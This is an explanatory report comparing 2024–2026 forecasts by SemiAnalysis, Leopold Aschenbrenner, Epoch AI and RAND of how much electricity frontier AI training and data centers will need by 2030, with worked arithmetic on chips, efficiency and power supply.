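# Will electricity limit the growth of AI computing? What AI forecasters have said, 2024 to 2026

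## From electricity to computing power: what was known by early 2024

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that consume electricity. Developers use the chips to train models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn patterns from a large share of the text on the internet. They then run the trained models for users, which the industry calls inference. Models have become more capable largely because developers use more computation to train them. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that this computation was growing about fourfold a year. More computation requires more chips and therefore more electricity, so forecasting AI progress partly means forecasting the supply of power plants, electrical transformers and cables.

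Since 2024, several forecasters have tried to predict how much power AI will need and whether anyone can supply it. They include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Epoch AI; the policy research organization RAND; and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Their numbers are hard to compare directly because some cover only the computing equipment and others the whole building, and some are for maximum power and others for average power.

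### What a data center does with its electricity

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Power is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or a billion watts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

The reference chip of 2023 and 2024 is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that draws up to 700 watts by Nvidia's specification. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculated that a standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10,200 watts in normal operation. That is 1,275 watts per GPU, of which 700 go to the GPU itself and 575 to ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Including storage, management servers and the switches that link servers together, they put the total at 1,389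 watts per GPU.

All of that is IT power, the electricity available to computing hardware, which SemiAnalysis calls critical IT power. The whole building uses more, mainly for cooling. Engineers pack AI chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly, and a cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors.

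Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Patel and colleagues gave 1.5 to 1.6 as typical for buildings that rent space to many companies, and under 1.3 as the target for most AI sites. They also called the measure flawed, because the fans inside a server count as IT equipment. Epoch AI applied a PUE of 1.2 to the H100 and its surrounding hardware and estimated about 1,700 watts of facility power per chip. The chip therefore uses less than half of the electricity. The same is true of Nvidia's later GB200 systems, for which Epoch AI estimates that a facility at full load needs 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU.

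Data centers rarely run at full load, however. Builders must size transformers, cables and cooling for the most power the equipment could draw, but actual consumption varies below that level. Experts consulted by Epoch AI estimated that data centers in general use 40 to 50% of their rated capacity on average. Epoch AI's figure for the largest AI sites is 60 to 80%. A forecast of capacity can therefore be nearly double a forecast of average draw, even if both are based on the same facts.

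Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses energy, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy itself. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that the world's data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, which works out to an average draw of 47 GW.

Patel and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,480 H100s, which needs 28.4 MW of IT capacity at 1,389 watts per H100. If the equipment runs at 80% of that capacity on average, it consumes 22.8 MW. A PUE of 1.25 brings the draw from the grid back up to 28.4 MW, because the two factors cancel. Over a year the cluster uses about 0.249 TWh, which costs $20.7 million at average US electricity prices.

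Forecasters often count capacity in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of operations a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers by the figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures speed, and the electricity needed per unit varies. By Epoch AI's late-2026 estimate, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s on 1,246 MW of IT power. That is about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,389 watts for an actual H100 and its supporting hardware.

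### From a gigawatt to a training run

In early 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues proposed a simple way to estimate the computation behind a model: multiply the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. Dividing a site's power by the watts each chip needs gives the number of chips, and the whole calculation then runs from electricity to training compute:

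**training compute = (facility power ÷ watts per chip, overhead included) × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization here means a chip's actual arithmetic speed as a share of its peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 80% in the cluster example described electricity use, which can stay high even when chips do arithmetic well below their peak speed.

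A campus with 1 GW of facility power can run about 590,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each. Each chip can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises nearly twice that speed, but that speed depends on a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. At 40% utilization, the campus delivers about 2.4e20 FLOP/s, or about 2e27 FLOP over a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds).

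Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP. One gigawatt of H100s could therefore train a model with roughly 100 times as much computation in a little over three months. This comparison depends on the GPT-4 figure, which Epoch AI inferred from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI gives the figure as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning it could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

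Real sites are now in this range. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could complete around 70 GPT-4-size training runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee used the same kind of arithmetic and the same GPT-4 estimate, so the result is not an independent test of the formula.

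The terms are multiplied together, so small disagreements about several of them can change the result a lot. Utilization of 30% cuts the result by a quarter. Training on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, doubles it. Time matters most, because chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computational performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Six years at that rate would give nearly six times as much computation from the same gigawatt. The example also devotes the entire campus to a single training run, but developers need chips for inference and experiments as well. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives figures for three companies, where the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing.

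### Four ways electricity could bind

Too little generating capacity would delay AI growth only until someone built more, unless fuel supply, pipelines or politics prevented construction. According to Epoch AI, American power plants had a combined capacity of around 1,200 GW and produced 477 GW on average in 2023, when all US data centers used about 20 GW. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, and the US added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010.

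Grid connection is slower. New power plants in the US have recently waited an average of five years for interconnection, the process of getting permission and equipment to join the grid. Transmission lines take about ten years, and a new transformer can take two. Developers can shorten these delays by generating power at the data center. According to Ostrovsky, Elon Musk's AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site into operation in 122 days. But developers also have to wait for turbines, because factories can make only so many. SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model* compares each known order with the manufacturer's production limit.

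The power available at a single location is capped. Large aluminum smelters, among the most power-hungry industrial sites, use up to about 1 GW, and the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW. In early 2024 Patel and colleagues stressed that the GPUs in a training cluster must be close together, ideally with every rack within 30 meters of the center of the network, to keep communication fast and cheap. If a training run must stay on one campus, the local power supply limits its size, but this doesn't cap the industry as a whole, because inference can run in many places and developers can split a training run between sites joined by fiber-optic cable. The cap at a single site has also been rising, with the record for IT power at one site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

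Cost could limit growth everywhere at once, because developers will stop expanding when electricity costs more than the computation is worth. In 2024 electricity was far from that expensive. An H100 cost around $30,000. Epoch AI estimated that building enough gas generation to run one would add $1,500 to $4,000, and operating that generation about $2,000 more, for a total of at most 20% of the chip's price. This share should grow, because the price of chips per operation falls faster than their energy use per operation. Epoch AI expected it to reach 40% by 2030, which would be noticeable but still a small expense for a company that has already decided to buy the chips.

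For a forecast with a fixed end date, a long delay has the same effect as a cap on the power supply. A plant that joins a five-year queue in 2026 cannot power a training run in 2030, however cheap its electricity, but it can supply its full output to one in 2032.

### SemiAnalysis counts the data centers

The article by Patel and colleagues, which SemiAnalysis published on March 13, 2024, was the first detailed attempt to measure these limits from the ground up. Its subtitle gave the conclusion: AI's ambitions were "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips". (SemiAnalysis later came to see chips as the limit.)

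SemiAnalysis builds its estimate from two directions. For supply, its analysts track individual data centers, both those of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and colocation sites, whose owners rent out space and power. In 2024, the commercial dataset behind the article, the *AI Datacenter Model*, drew on property records, electricity use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. The dataset, now called the *Datacenter Industry Model*, also uses building permits and covers more than 6,000 facilities. Filings reveal a project before construction starts, satellite images then show foundations and steel, and the size of the generator yard and cooling plant indicates how much power the finished building can handle. For regions outside North America, the 2024 article relied on totals from another firm, Structure Research.

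Analysts estimate demand by forecasting shipments of each type of AI chip and multiplying them by the power each chip and its supporting hardware need. They then compare this demand with the sites under construction to see which companies and regions will run short.

Patel and colleagues forecast that worldwide demand for data center IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, with AI using about 40 GW. Annual growth would rise from 12–15% to 25%, and US capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027. These totals are what chip shipments would require. They warned that construction would not keep pace so smoothly and that a "real power crunch" was coming.

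They also described a shortage of data centers suited to AI, which could limit a country even if it generated ample electricity. Most colocation buildings could deliver about 12 kilowatts per rack, barely enough for one eight-GPU server, so tenants had to leave rows of racks empty to concentrate power and cooling on the rest. Refitting an old building was expensive and sometimes impossible. Meta halted data center projects already in planning and redesigned them for AI.

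The diagnosis also varied by country. According to the paper, China was the best in the world at building power plants and would probably lead in gigawatt-scale data centers unless US export controls cut it off from AI chips. In Europe, the obstacles were expensive electricity and restrictive regulation.

Much of the article disputes other people's estimates, starting with those Patel and colleagues thought too low. The International Energy Agency had projected that AI data centers would use 90 TWh in 2026, which they converted to about 10 GW of IT capacity, or 7.3 million H100s. They expected Nvidia alone to have shipped more than 5 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2024, and AI demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025. Their conversion assumes steady use. At 60% average load and a PUE of 1.25, the same 90 TWh would correspond to nearly 14 GW, which makes the disagreement smaller but still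 large. They dismissed McKinsey's estimates as an arbitrary growth rate with attractive charts.

At the other extreme, some commentators were repeating a worst case of data centers using 7,933 TWh, or 24% of the world's electricity, by 2030. That figure came from research older than the AI boom, and Patel and colleagues objected that many such estimates extrapolate from internet traffic, a poor guide to what AI chips consume. They expected data centers to use 4.5% of the world's electricity by then. They also corrected Musk's claim that AI computing capacity was growing tenfold every six months. Their supply-chain data showed growth of 50 to 60% per quarter, or about two and a half times in six months, though they agreed with him that transformers and electricity would become scarce. Koomey and Masanet also complain, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, that many recent assessments of AI's effects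 lack rigor.

The forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power at full load, or about 21 GW of IT power. If data center power needs keep doubling roughly every year, as Ostrovsky reports they have, IT power should end 2026 near the 40 GW that SemiAnalysis predicted. The match is approximate, since buyers do not install every chip at once. Data centers used around 1.5% of the world's electricity according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), still far below the 4.5% forecast for 2030.

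Outsiders have little means of checking the count. Only paying subscribers can read the second half of the article, which analyzes transformers, generating capacity and construction spending, and SemiAnalysis sells the site-level data separately to cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors. These customers have money at stake and will notice mistakes, but a firm that sells data on scarce capacity also benefits when people believe capacity is scarce. The sample size is uncertain too, since one version of SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* gives over 3,500 North American data centers and another gives 1,100. The forecasts are identical in both, which suggests that the headline totals rest mainly on chip shipments. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* provided a free alternative, which infers the power of the largest sites from the cooling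 equipment visible in satellite images.

SemiAnalysis forecasts capacity and the costs and emissions of that capacity, but makes no claim of its own about the risks of AI. Later in 2024, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI used its figures in their forecasts about AI itself.

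## Two forecasts of 2024: Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI

Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI published their forecasts within three months of each other. For 2030, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 GW, roughly 17 times the 6 GW or so that Epoch AI expected the largest training run to need. Both projected roughly a 10,000-fold increase in computation over GPT-4, so they disagree mainly about how much electricity that computation takes.

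### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His electricity forecast is in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Training compute had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, and he assumed the largest clusters would grow at the same rate, or tenfold every two years.

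| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 10 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 100 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 10,000 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The first row rests on public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. An equivalent cluster of H100s would cost $500 million, assuming that each H100 costs $25,000 and that GPUs make up about half the cost of a cluster. Cost rises more slowly than size in the later rows because Aschenbrenner expected a dollar to buy about 35% more computation each year.

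Aschenbrenner allowed for no such improvement in power. In every row, he multiplied the number of H100-equivalents by 1 kilowatt, a round number somewhat below SemiAnalysis' 1.4 kilowatts for an actual H100. He thought efficiency gains would be limited once designers had fully specialized their chips for AI. But chips were less efficient in 2022 than the H100 and should be more efficient in 2030, so a constant figure is probably too low at the start and too high at the end. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, puts GPT-4's cluster at 22 MW, about twice Aschenbrenner's figure.

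A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner expected total demand to be several times higher, since companies also need chips for inference and several may build giant clusters. In his rough projection, AI worldwide would use as much electricity in 2030 as the US produced in 2024.

Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint on the supply-side" and thought it was already the limit for the clusters planned for 2026 and 2028. American power plants had little spare capacity, and long-term contracts tied up much of their output. Buyers might wait a year for GPUs, but longer for power, land and permits. Chips seemed easier to get, because AI used less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. He argued that power would run short before chip factories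 did because a smartphone's processor is idle most of the time, while an AI chip runs near full power around the clock. Switching a factory from phone chips to AI chips therefore raises electricity demand even if the factory produces no more silicon.

### Can American gas supply 100 GW?

Aschenbrenner's solution was natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW in ordinary generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. Other customers already burn this gas, so a 100 GW cluster would need new wells. He estimated about 1,200, each producing about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. A rig drills three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs in 2024, so adding 40 would return it to its 2019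 level of about 80.

These figures are not quite consistent. By his conversion rates, 100 GW would require 14.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day with combined-cycle plants, or 1,440 wells, and 2,400 wells with ordinary generators. Forty rigs would take 12 to 20 months to drill that many. He also thought that drilling two new wells a month would maintain production, assuming each well produced 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime. But 1,200 wells would together produce that much in 40 hours, so drillers would have to replace about 18 wells a month, which would take six rigs. Neither correction changes his conclusion that the US has enough gas.

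The power plants would cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW, a tenth of the price of the trillion-dollar cluster. Epoch AI used a similar figure of about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment that captures 95% of the carbon dioxide. Even at the higher price, the plants would cost only a quarter as much as the cluster.

Aschenbrenner recognized that turbines would be harder to get than gas, but he thought developers could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. By May 2026, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Pipelines are another weak point in his forecast. Epoch AI cited the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, who saw pipeline construction as a potential obstacle and thought renewable energy might be more practical. Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is good evidence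 that fuel and money would not prevent a 100 GW cluster, but much weaker evidence that anyone could finish one by 2030.

Aschenbrenner considered the remaining barriers "entirely self-made", blaming climate commitments, slow permitting and environmental review. "The power constraint can, must, and will be solved," he wrote, which is a political demand as much as a forecast. Fortune (2026) later reported that he runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund with big bets on power generation, so he now has a financial interest in the question.

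### Epoch AI's estimate of demand

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts of facility power, for a total of 27 MW. After six more years of growth, the largest training run would use about 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times the computation used to train Llama. With the same chips and methods, that run would need 136 GW.

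Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this figure. Chips had been performing 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, which makes them about four times as efficient after six years. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which the H100 can process twice as fast. Training runs had also been getting longer by about 20% a year since 2010, which would make them three times as long by 2030, and a developer who trains for three times as long needs only a third of the power. Together these changes divide the power by 24:

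**27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.7 GW**

Epoch AI rounded the result to 6 GW.

### Its estimate of supply

Epoch AI thought a single campus would likely reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania, although two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus that might need 5 GW. The head of NextEra said sites for 1 GW existed, but finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. All of Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, had about 5 GW of capacity across nearly 300 data centers.

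A 5 GW campus falls slightly short of the trend. It would need more than 300 days to complete a 2e29 FLOP run, and elsewhere in the report Epoch AI assumed that runs would last no more than nine months. To stay on trend, a developer would probably have to combine several sites.

Splitting a training run across sites is technically possible because training proceeds in batches. Each site can process part of a batch, and the sites need to exchange updates only once the batch is finished. Epoch AI considered a fiber-optic loop of 11,000 km connecting the major US data center hubs. Signals would need about 0.11 seconds for each exchange, which would allow 240 million updates in 300 days. The amount of data to send is a tighter limit, but Epoch AI expected connections fast enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

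To estimate the power available to such a network, Epoch AI began with the average consumption of US data centers, just over 20 GW. Data centers use around half of their capacity, so total capacity was about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and analysts, would bring it to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary data centers, which had about 37 GW, would grow 8% a year and need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI then assumed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity, as it thought Google did in 2024, and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

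**(90 GW − 60 GW) × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW**

After allowing for uncertainty in each number, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW. The range is wide largely because the calculation gives AI only the capacity that other data centers don't use. If total capacity grew 10% a year and nothing else in the calculation changed, AI would have only 12 GW and the largest training run about 3 GW. At 20% growth, the largest training run could have almost 16 GW. The method is conservative, since Epoch AI assumed that power companies would build no more than the forecasts implied, whereas Aschenbrenner was estimating what the country could build if it made AI a national priority.

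### Power binds before chips

The central supply estimate of 8 GW exceeds the 6 GW that the trend requires, so Epoch AI concluded that power would probably not stop the trend before 2030, though it expected power to be the first limit beyond that point. With the same efficiency gains, 8 GW would support a run of nearly 3e29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The main obstacles to making more chips were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-speed memory itself.

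The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI's ranges overlap. It estimated a limit of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP from power and 1e29 to 5e30 from chips, so chips could easily be the tighter limit. Epoch AI also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has made expansions of around 100 GW before, while new chip factories need enormous investment and scarce specialists. Data was the least certain limit, at 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, and communication delays between chips would matter only beyond about 3e30.

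Epoch AI did not expect the price of electricity to stop developers either, even if electricity cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. It based that figure on the assumption that a dollar would buy eight times as much computing capacity as in 2024, while each unit of capacity would need a quarter of the power. It also assumed that developers would pay for carbon capture, so gas plants without it would cost less.

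### Why one forecast is 100 GW and the other 6

The two forecasts are much closer before Epoch AI applies its efficiency gains.

| | Aschenbrenner | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed, at 2024 precision and run length | 100 million | 80 million |
| Power per H100 | 1,000 watts | 1,700 watts |
| Power before efficiency gains | 100 GW | 136 GW |
| Reduction for efficiency gains | none | 24-fold |
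| Power in 2030 | 100 GW | 5.7 GW |

Epoch AI's wattage is the better figure for an H100 because it includes cooling and losses in the building. Epoch AI later estimated a ratio of 2.44 for GB200 facilities, and multiplying the H100's 700 watts by that ratio again gives about 1,700. The factor of 24 implicitly assumes that more efficient chips reduce a building's power in proportion, which happens only if the other equipment improves at the same rate. The ratio barely changed between these two generations, which supports that assumption.

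The fourfold gain in chip efficiency looks realistic or even low. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a 7.5-fold gain over six years, but it covers only leading chips. For a broader set, EPRI and Epoch AI reported 26% a year, which implies a fourfold gain over the same period. Nvidia's B200 was 62% more efficient than the H100 after two years, or about 27% a year, so the most recent evidence from Nvidia supports the slower rate.

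Lower precision probably saves less than Epoch AI assumed. Developers do seem to be making the switch, and Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projected that 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028. But chips don't reach their theoretical speed in practice. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* found that 8-bit training on B200 chips was 1.33 times as fast as 16-bit. Training at 4 bits, which Epoch AI had left out as unproven, was 1.59 times as fast, although NVIDIA had to keep some layers at 16 bits to prevent training from failing. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, on small models, but it has little reason to understate the speed of its chips.

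Longer training runs are the hardest part to judge. Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, fast enough to reach seven months well before 2030. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. A threefold increase would stay within that limit, but competition may keep runs shorter. EPRI and Epoch AI expected growth of only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, which would make runs 1.8 to 3 times as long.

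The 2030 run needs 14 GW with the least favorable of these figures, which lower the factor of 24 to about 10, and 3 GW with the most favorable, which raise it to 45. In 2025, Epoch AI revised its estimate to 4 to 16 GW. All of these estimates are far below Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, which is therefore much too high for a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4. But 14 GW is well above the 8 GW that Epoch AI expected one company to have, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the trend can last until 2030 depends on getting most of the efficiency gains, or on supply growing faster than utilities had forecast.

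The 100 GW cluster could still be built if developers used more efficient chips to do more computation with the same amount of power. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would expect this if chips unexpectedly became far more efficient. EPRI and Epoch AI also warned that better chips might speed up the growth of training compute and leave power demand unchanged. With Epoch AI's efficiency gains, 100 GW would support a run of about 3.5e30 FLOP, nearly 20 times larger than the run Epoch AI projected. Chip production would have to be near the top of Epoch AI's range to supply enough chips. Growth could also exceed both forecasts, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of training compute at fivefold a year in November 2026.

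### When AGI might arrive, and where

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI. He thought the trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In his table, $100 billion falls between the clusters of 2026 and 2028, so the power required is between 1 and 10 GW. Epoch AI's estimates of supply for 2030 cover most of that range. If both are right, a power shortage might delay AGI by a year or two compared with Aschenbrenner's trend, but not far beyond 2030. This conclusion depends more on his $100 billion assumption than on anything about electricity, and he gives no calculation for that assumption in the chapter.

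Epoch AI compared amounts of computation and made no prediction about AGI. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which could produce only rudimentary text. A 2e29 FLOP run would be another 10,000-fold increase, and Epoch AI thought it might bring an equally drastic advance by 2030. Epoch AI left open whether companies would pay for it. The chips alone would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the developer trained for six months instead of three. But Epoch AI pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labor would justify investments of trillions of dollars.

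Aschenbrenner worried that a power shortage would lead American companies to build their data centers in the Middle East, where governments were offering abundant electricity and money. He feared that a host government, or spies with physical access, could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and perhaps pass them to China. The host could also seize the data center to build AGI itself, or gain influence by threatening to. He was less worried about making chips abroad, which he compared to having uranium deposits in another country, than about putting the AGI data center there, which he compared to building and storing nuclear weapons abroad. He therefore wanted the U.S. government to exempt data center projects from environmental review and override state utility regulation, even if this set back climate goals.

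This argument assumes that developers who cannot find 10 GW at one American site will go abroad. Epoch AI gave that some support, noting that the United Arab Emirates had a friendly approval process for new power. But developers could also split the cluster between several American sites. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that dividing the power among 100 locations would make it "a lot easier" to find. If distributed training works as well as Epoch AI expected, American sites could supply roughly the amount of power that Aschenbrenner thought sufficient for AGI, and companies would have less reason to accept the risks of building in the Gulf. War has since added another risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

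## Projections of 2025: RAND, Epoch AI and their critics

In January 2025 Pilz, Mahmood and Heim published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* for RAND. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI had focused on the largest cluster or training run. RAND also estimated that all the world's AI data centers would need 327 GW by 2030. In August, Epoch AI and EPRI put that total at a little over 100 GW. But the two studies have similar estimates for the largest training run, which matters more than the global total for how capable the best models become.

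### RAND's 327 GW

RAND derived AI's total power demand from the supply of AI chips. According to Epoch AI and EPRI, RAND used a growth rate of 70% a year, the middle of the range that Epoch AI had given in 2024 for chip production, and estimated AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter summary, gives 10 GW of added demand during 2025 and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All the world's data centers had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022.

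RAND extrapolated the growth of training compute and found that a single training run could need up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, unless developers spread it over several sites. These figures and the 327 GW describe demand if the trends continue. RAND did not predict that anyone would supply so much power, and it based its policy argument on the possibility that the US won't.

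TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprints RAND's list of obstacles. Grid connection takes four to seven years in places such as Virginia. Transmission lines need permits from several states and often meet local opposition. Data centers need their own permits for backup generators, and environmental rules and commitments exclude some of the power that is easiest to get. Like Aschenbrenner, RAND feared that American companies would respond by building abroad. Host countries could then use AI on a larger scale and might gain economic and military advantages. Cyberattacks would also be a greater danger because American oversight is limited there. RAND suggested simpler permitting and more efficient chips, and discussed possible reforms again in a later study, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*.

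The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had made a similar argument in 2024. IFP estimated that AI's power needs could grow by more than 130 GW worldwide by 2030, while the US was forecast to add only 30 GW of generation for all purposes. If those trends continued, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad, and the US government would have less oversight of how developers train and release powerful models. But IFP also warned that building data centers in the US would achieve little without much better security, since a thief can run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train.

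In 2025 there was little sign that American developers were moving their AI data centers abroad. Epoch AI and EPRI listed nine of the largest AI sites and projects, and only one, OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates, was outside the United States. It would open with 200 MW by 2026 and later reach 1 GW and perhaps 5 GW. The list is a selection and covers only four American developers, but it suggests that they could still find sites in the United States for their first gigawatt or two.

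### How fourfold growth in compute becomes 4 to 16 GW

Epoch AI and EPRI used the same method as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, but expressed it in yearly growth rates:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time)**

At recent rates this gives 2.27-fold growth a year, close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly from the clusters behind leading models. The forecast for 2025 to 2030 changes two of the terms. Efficiency grows by 33% a year, or 52% if developers also switch to 8-bit training. Training time grows by only 10 to 20% a year, because leading runs already lasted about 100 days and would pass 400 days within six years if they kept lengthening at 26% a year.

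| Growth per year | Recent trend | Slower power growth | Faster power growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Chip efficiency | 1.4 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Training time | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Power | 2.27 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Epoch AI then drew random combinations of values from these ranges, and also let compute growth vary between 3.6-fold and 4.9-fold a year. The median result was 2.6-fold growth in power a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. Growth within that range would multiply power by 52 to 205 over five years. The trend line for leading models was at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, so the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

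The starting point matters as much as the growth rates. xAI had already trained Grok 3 on a cluster of about 150 MW, and the same growth from there would lead to 8 to 31 GW. Epoch AI preferred to use a trend because it didn't want to rely on one or two models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected slower growth, a doubling every year, but still reached 9 GW in 2030, which implies a starting point of about 280 MW.

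The upper half of the range is also doubtful because it assumes that developers who can't train for longer will buy bigger clusters. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, as Epoch AI and EPRI acknowledged. Power would then stay on its historical trend and reach about 4 GW. Epoch AI also cautioned that it had not modeled supply in detail and that so much power might not be feasible by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, has since adopted the 4 to 16 GW range as the power the largest training runs will need at current growth rates.

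RAND's 8 GW is near the middle of that range, but the agreement is weak evidence for either forecast because both extrapolate the same growth in training compute.

### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI and EPRI started from almost the same estimate of AI power capacity as RAND. They put AI servers' use at about 15% of the world's data center electricity in 2024, or 7 GW on average, which corresponds to 10 GW of capacity at 70% load. They then projected the total for 2030 in four ways.

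| Method | Annual growth | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing power, less efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW |
| Chip production, at RAND's rate | 70% | 140 GW |
| Cloud companies' spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% (spending) | 100 GW |
| Cloud companies' spending, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast it | 5% (spending) | 60 GW |

They concluded from these that more than 100 GW worldwide was plausible. They assumed that half would be in the US, which gives more than 50 GW, or about 4% of the country's generating capacity. The American share could be higher, since the US had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers.

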